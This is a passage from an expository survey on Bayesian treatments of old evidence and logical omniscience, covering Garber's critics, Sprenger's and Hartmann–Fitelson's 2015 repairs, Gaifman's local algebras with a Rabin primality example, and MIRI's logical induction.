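The last step uses the controversial condition, the one about S. Suppose someone thinks h is as likely to entail a falsehood about the tides as the truth. Then P(S) is twice P(R), so P(h | R) is twice P(h | S) and hence at least twice P(h). If P(h) is 0.6, P(h | R) would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible. Eells made this objection, and *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger 2015) also attributes it to John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Sprenger adds that making definite predictions may make a theory more worth pursuing but is no reason to think it more likely to be true.

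A theory can gain support even when Jeffrey's condition fails. Eells imagines a pessimistic investigator who realises that Einstein's equations must yield a precise prediction about Mercury, and expects it to be wrong. Suppose the theory's initial probability is 0.6, and the investigator gives a probability of 0.2 to its entailing the observed orbit, 0.2 to its entailing a different one and 0.6 to its entailing neither. If the investigator would give the theory 0.9 in the first case, 0 in the second and 0.7 in the third, then learning that it entails one orbit or the other lowers the theory's probability from 0.6 to 0.45. Learning that it entails the observed orbit then raises that probability to 0.9.

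Earman considered replacing Jeffrey's condition with the assumption that the scientist is certain from the start that the theory entails either the evidence or its negation. He rejected this as too strong because Einstein's 1915 paper did not prove that its solution of the equations was the only one. Eells concludes that no single condition will cover every case, and recommends studying particular episodes in the history of science. Garber had also left such studies to be done. They would have to show that the scientists were at first unsure of the entailment, and that discovering it raised their confidence in the theory. Garber reports that Glymour, in discussion, thought the facts about Einstein fitted the account.

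### Two repairs from 2015

Sprenger drops Jeffrey's condition and uses the probabilities of an imagined scientist who understands the theory but doesn't know the record of observations, so E is still uncertain for this scientist. The main new assumption is that if a theory is false, whether it entails E has no bearing on whether E is true. For example, suppose Steven has to cancel a ski trip and mentions that he would have bought a winter jacket if he had gone. His friends learn nothing from this about whether he will buy one now.

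Suppose the imagined scientist gives T a probability of 0.25 and thinks there is an even chance that T entails E, whether or not T is true. E is certain if T is true and entails it, and has a probability of 0.2 otherwise. Then P(E | T) is 0.6 and P(E | not T) is 0.2, so taking E into account raises the probability of T to 0.5. Learning that T entails E raises it again, to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15) = 0.625. Sprenger proves that the second rise always occurs if E is not too probable when T is true but doesn't entail it. If the entailment is equally likely whether T is true or false, as in this example, the second rise occurs as long as that probability of E is below 1.

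Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that the historical question is about people who already knew E when they had the insight. Sprenger's calculation takes E into account before the entailment, but it starts from probabilities that Einstein did not have in 1915.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replace entailment with explanation. They consider two claims, that the theory adequately explains the fact and that its nearest competitor does, and give four conditions under which learning the first claim supports the theory. Their result does not depend on how probable the fact is. Howson replies that a person's background information already includes standards for a good explanation. If the theory meets those standards, that follows logically from the background information,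 so a coherent person must already have been certain of it. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but finds both 2015 repairs either unsound or poorly motivated.

### What the atomic sentence means

In *The problem of old evidence*, van Fraassen (1988) doubts that Garber has shown that scientists learn an entailment. Condition (K*) requires only that B be true whenever A and [A entails B] are both true, and "A and B" meets that requirement as well as "A entails B" does. A stubborn Bayesian could say that Einstein must have conditionalized on something, label this unknown "h entails e", and prove the same theorems.

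To specify what "entails" means, van Fraassen adds a version of conditional proof, the rule that if one can always get from A to B, then A entails B. In probabilistic terms, if B is certain given A on every relevant alternative set of beliefs, the person must be certain that A entails B. If the relevant alternatives are the beliefs a person could reach by learning more, then someone who knows e is certain of e in all of them, because conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1. That person must then already be certain that h entails e, so Glymour's problem returns. The alternatives could instead include the beliefs of people who don't know e, but van Fraassen thinks it hopeless to work out what physicists would have believed if astronomers had missed Mercury's shift for a century.

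Garber's calculator also leaves out the meanings of h and e, so he can say that leaving out the meaning of [h entails e] is no worse. But the theorems then hold for any sentence that obeys (K*), and only historical evidence can show that Einstein learned an entailment.

Howson objects that Garber has the wrong evidence. Almost all physicists, including Einstein, have said that Mercury's orbit confirmed relativity, whereas Garber's evidence, "h entails e", is in effect a statement of pure mathematics. Howson accepts that discovering the entailment was almost certainly the immediate cause of the rise in confidence, but argues that a drug could also cause such a rise and nobody would call the drug evidence. Howson instead measures how strongly the orbit favours relativity over its rival without setting the orbit's probability to 1, which answers the ahistorical question. On the historical question,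 Howson and Garber largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether to call it confirmation.

Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, suggest that scientists gain confidence in a theory as they become surer that it is the only way to account for the known facts. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* starts from the idea that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments and argues that the other solutions already depend on something similar.

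### Tautologies and limited resources

Garber's theory still requires a person to be certain of every tautology in the local language. Eells objects that this requirement is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because a coherent person must be certain even of tautologies that are too long for anyone to recognise. It is too weak because a coherent person may give any probability to "Everything that is red is red", which is obviously true. The local language cannot analyse "everything", so it treats the whole sentence as atomic. A richer local language would have the same problem, because it would have unmanageably long logical truths of its own and leave out other simple ones.

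Eells also points out that two pairs of sentences can have the same logical form even though the local language represents that form for one pair and treats the sentences in the other as atomic. Garber's theory requires certainty about the conditional for the first pair but allows doubt about the entailment for the second. Howson calls this "selective blindness". Garber's optional rule does not remove it, because the rule covers only sentences whose structure the local language represents. Eells would prefer that the complexity of a logical fact determine whether an agent may doubt it, but does not define a measure of complexity.

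Gaifman objected in 2004 that Garber's reasoner still knows all tautologies and has unlimited resources. A truth table for a sentence with 300 atomic parts has 2^300 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

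## Gaifman in 2004: probabilities for reasoners with limited deduction

A theory for reasoners with limited resources has to limit which proofs count for them. Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) does this by restricting which sentences a proof may contain. Gaifman begins his case for this approach with a dispute about whether limited deduction is a defect.

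### Mersenne's mistake

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as prime. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it is not, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole found its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Multiplying these two numbers is enough to show that Mersenne was wrong. Because he also accepted ordinary arithmetic, his beliefs were inconsistent, although nobody proved this for more than two centuries.

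The philosopher Isaac Levi held that believing something is a kind of commitment. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all their consequences, much as someone who signs a contract is bound by clauses they haven't read. Levi did not expect anyone to meet this commitment in full, but he held that people should do better where they can, with the help of training, therapy or aids such as calculators. On this view, logical omniscience describes what people are committed to, and they fall short of it because their powers of deduction are limited.

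Gaifman objects that limited deduction is part of what thinking is. People think through a problem by moving from one sentence to the next because they can't see all the consequences at once. A being that could see them all would have nothing to work out. Better aids do not remove the limit, since for any computer with finite memory, some theorems have proofs that are too long.

Mersenne's case also shows that Levi's commitments reveal little about a person who has made a mistake. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so although Mersenne correctly listed 2^31 − 1 as prime, on Levi's account he was equally committed to its being composite. The same is true of anyone else with a false belief about arithmetic.

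A defender of Levi can reply that commitments explain why Cole's multiplication obliged people to give up Mersenne's claim, since arithmetic already committed them to its falsehood. Gaifman can explain this too, because in his theory the demands on a person grow as the person reasons with more sentences.

### The local algebra

A reasoner works with a finite set S of sentences, some of which are axioms that the reasoner accepts outright. A local proof is a list of sentences, all in S, in which each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference.

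The usual probability axioms then hold within S, with local proofs in place of proofs in general:

1. If A has a local proof, then P(A) = 1.
2. If local proofs lead from A to B and from B to A, then P(A) = P(B).
3. If a local proof shows that A and B cannot both be true, and "A or B" is in S, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Sentences outside S have no probability. Gaifman calls the resulting structure a local algebra. In ordinary logic, the sentences of a language form an algebra under "and", "or" and "not" once one treats equivalent sentences as the same. A local algebra treats two sentences as the same only when their equivalence has a local proof.

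For example, suppose the axioms are a, "if a then b" and "if b then c", and the only rule of inference is that B follows from A and "if A then B". Suppose also that the reasoner has not yet added the third axiom to S.

| Sentences in S | What has a local proof | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| a, "if a then b", b, c | a, "if a then b", b | P(b) = 1, but P(c) may be 0.6 |
| The same, and "if b then c" | All of them | P(b) = 1 and P(c) = 1 |

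In the first row, the reasoner must be certain of b, because all three sentences of its proof are in S. Nothing in S connects c with the other sentences, so the reasoner may pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on it. Adding the missing axiom, "if b then c", to S completes the proof and raises P(c) to 1. Conditionalization within the original set cannot represent this change, because the axiom had no probability there. In a realistic case, the missing part of the proof might run to thousands of lines.

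Mersenne's set contained the sentence "2^67 − 1 is prime" but no sentence that gave the number as the product of its two factors. After Cole wrote down that factorization, anyone who added it to their own set, along with the few steps connecting it to Mersenne's claim, could no longer accept the claim without violating the axioms.

Savage's bettor can also satisfy the axioms. The bettor's set S can contain the ten possible values of the remote digit of π, and the fact that exactly one is correct, without containing the computation. The ten probabilities must then add up to 1, and the bettor can assign 1/10 to each. Unlike in the 1964 framework, "if these axioms hold, the digit is 7" must have probability 1 only if S contains a proof of it. The same is true of a tautology with 300 atomic parts, which Garber's reasoner has to be certain of.

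### Restricting sentences instead of steps

A more obvious way to model limited deduction is to cap the number of steps in a proof, as Hacking had suggested. Gaifman objects that entailment is then no longer transitive. Suppose the cap is ten steps, and the shortest proof of B from A takes eight steps, of C from B seven, and of C from A fifteen. Then A entails B and B entails C, but A does not entail C. Equivalence is no longer transitive either, so one cannot treat equivalent sentences as the same, which the algebra requires.

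In any case, a cap on proof length would not prevent logical omniscience, because short proofs can be chained. If the rules require P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(C), then P(A) ≤ P(C) follows by arithmetic, even though the proof from A to C exceeds the cap.

Local proofs avoid both problems. If one local proof leads from A to B and another from B to C, all their lines are in S, so joining them gives a local proof from A to C. A long proof is unavailable only if S lacks some of the sentences it needs.

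Gaifman and Hacking also treat someone who overlooks an easy inference differently. Hacking allows the person who sets off for the bank on a public holiday to be certain of both premises but not of the conclusion that the bank is closed. In Gaifman's theory, anyone with all three sentences in S must be certain of the conclusion, because the proof takes a single step. The person walking to the bank must therefore have left one of the sentences out of S, most likely the one about the bank's opening hours, which has no probability for them at that moment.

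This keeps the probability axioms intact wherever probabilities exist, but it implies that the person had no degree of belief that the bank closes on public holidays until the question came up. That is odd, because they would agree at once if asked. Gaifman accepts that beliefs and personal probabilities shift with context in this way. The local algebra also depends on the choice of inference rules more than ordinary logic does. A proof that takes one line under one set of rules may need several intermediate sentences under another, and S may not contain them.

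### Testing a number for primality

Gaifman applies his theory to a test for prime numbers that the computer scientist Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s. The test takes an odd number N, where N − 1 = 2^s × d and d is odd. It picks a random number b from 1 to N − 1 and computes the remainder when b^d is divided by N. It then squares the remainder and divides by N to get a new remainder, repeating this step up to s − 1 times. If N is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is N − 1. If neither happens, N is certainly composite, even though the test has not found a factor.

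For example, if N = 15, then N − 1 is 2 × 7, so s = 1 and d = 7. If b is 2, then b^d is 128, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. Since 8 is neither 1 nor 14, the number 15 is composite.

A test is negative if it finds no such sign that N is composite. A prime always tests negative, while a composite number tests negative for at most a quarter of the possible choices of b. (For 15, only 1 and 14 give a negative result.) If b is chosen independently at random for each of ten tests, the probability that all ten are negative is therefore 1 if N is prime and at most 4^(−10), about one in a million, if N is composite.

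Even a logically omniscient person accepts these two figures, because they concern the random choice of b. Using Bayes' theorem to get from them to the probability that N is prime requires a prior probability that N is prime, which for an omniscient person is already 0 or 1. In a local algebra, this prior can lie between 0 and 1 as long as S contains no proof that settles whether N is prime.

Gaifman's example is 2^400 − 593, a number with 121 digits. Suppose its prior probability of being prime is 1/1000. After ten negative tests,

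P(composite | ten negatives) ≤ (0.999 × 4^(−10)) / (0.001 + 0.999 × 4^(−10)) ≈ 0.00095.

This is less than 2^(−10) (about 0.00098), so the probability that the number is prime exceeds 1 − 2^(−10). Another ten negative tests would reduce the probability that it is composite to less than one in a billion. The prior is conservative, since the rule of thumb 1/ln N gives a probability of about 1 in 277 that a number of this size is prime.

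A little arithmetic can improve such a prior. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a friend who sees the number 7614829 on a passing car and offers odds of ten to one that it is composite. The rule of thumb gives a probability of about 6% that it is prime. Checking that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it raises this to more than 20%, which makes it worth betting on prime. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but it was reasonable given what the bettor had worked out.

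Gaifman compares testing a number with testing a stone. Suppose one stone in a thousand in a heap is a gem, and each test passes every gem but at most a quarter of the fakes. If someone draws a stone at random and it passes ten independent tests, the calculation is the same as for 2^400 − 593. But the tester could not work out what the stone is made of just by thinking, whereas the expression "2^400 − 593" contains all the information needed to determine whether the number is prime.

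Philosophers usually require people to base their probabilities on their total evidence, meaning everything they know. This seems to forbid treating 2^400 − 593 as an arbitrary large number. Gaifman revises the rule so that reasoners have to use all the evidence whose relevance they can work out with their resources. Someone who can see that the number ends in 3 has to consider that neither 2 nor 5 divides it, just as someone testing a stone can't ignore that it is the wrong colour. Reasoners don't have to consider consequences they have no means of deriving.

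In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found an exact test for primality whose running time grows only as a power of the number of digits. Until then, only random tests were known to settle primality in that kind of time. Someone who runs the exact test on 2^400 − 593 has a proof and no longer needs the probability, but the test's existence does not change what someone with only ten negative results should believe. The exact test is slower, so programs that need large primes still rely on random tests. Doubling the number of digits multiplies the exact test's running time by about 64 in improved versions, compared with about 8 for one of Rabin's tests using ordinary multiplication.

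### Omniscience within the set

Gaifman admits one idealization, that the reasoner finds every proof S contains. This may be a modest demand on a computer. If the only rule of inference is the one in the example with a, b and c, a program can find everything provable from the axioms by going through a set of n sentences at most n times, adding whatever follows on each pass. People are less reliable, since someone can have all the lines of a proof in front of them and fail to put them together. Under Gaifman's axioms, this person is incoherent. The reasoner must therefore still be omniscient, but only about a set that can be made small enough for the reasoner's resources.

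The axioms also don't determine which sentences to add to S next, or what probability to give a sentence that S does not settle. In the example, c could have had probability 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.6.

### Logical induction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies how to make advanced AI safe, took up this last question in the 2010s. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out that proposals like Hacking's relax the rules of probability until someone finds a proof, but leave open what probabilities to assign before then.

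Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as daily market prices for tickets that pay $1 if a sentence is true. They require that no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unbounded profits while risking only a limited amount. If a ticket for "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one every day and, once a proof appeared, gain 50 cents on each new ticket, so the price has to rise. Their algorithm meets this criterion, but it is too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees concern only the long run.

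Each price converges to a limit, and the limits form a coherent measure over models, as in Gaifman's 1964 paper, but they do not satisfy the Gaifman condition. In Laurent's online discussion *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013), Abram Demski explains why no computable method can satisfy it, even in the limit. Once a reasoner has learned all the quantifier-free truths of arithmetic, the condition settles every other sentence correctly, one quantifier at a time, and no program can approximate the result.

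Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that weakening the condition does not remove the conflict. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a reasoner that meets some plausible coherence requirements becomes certain of true "for every x" sentences as examples accumulate, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y". Marcus Hutter replied to Demski that the condition is an ideal to approximate, and that he knew of no other way to learn general laws correctly. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel find that the most natural weaker framework, based on provability, allows probabilities that can be defined in arithmetic but that no program can compute.
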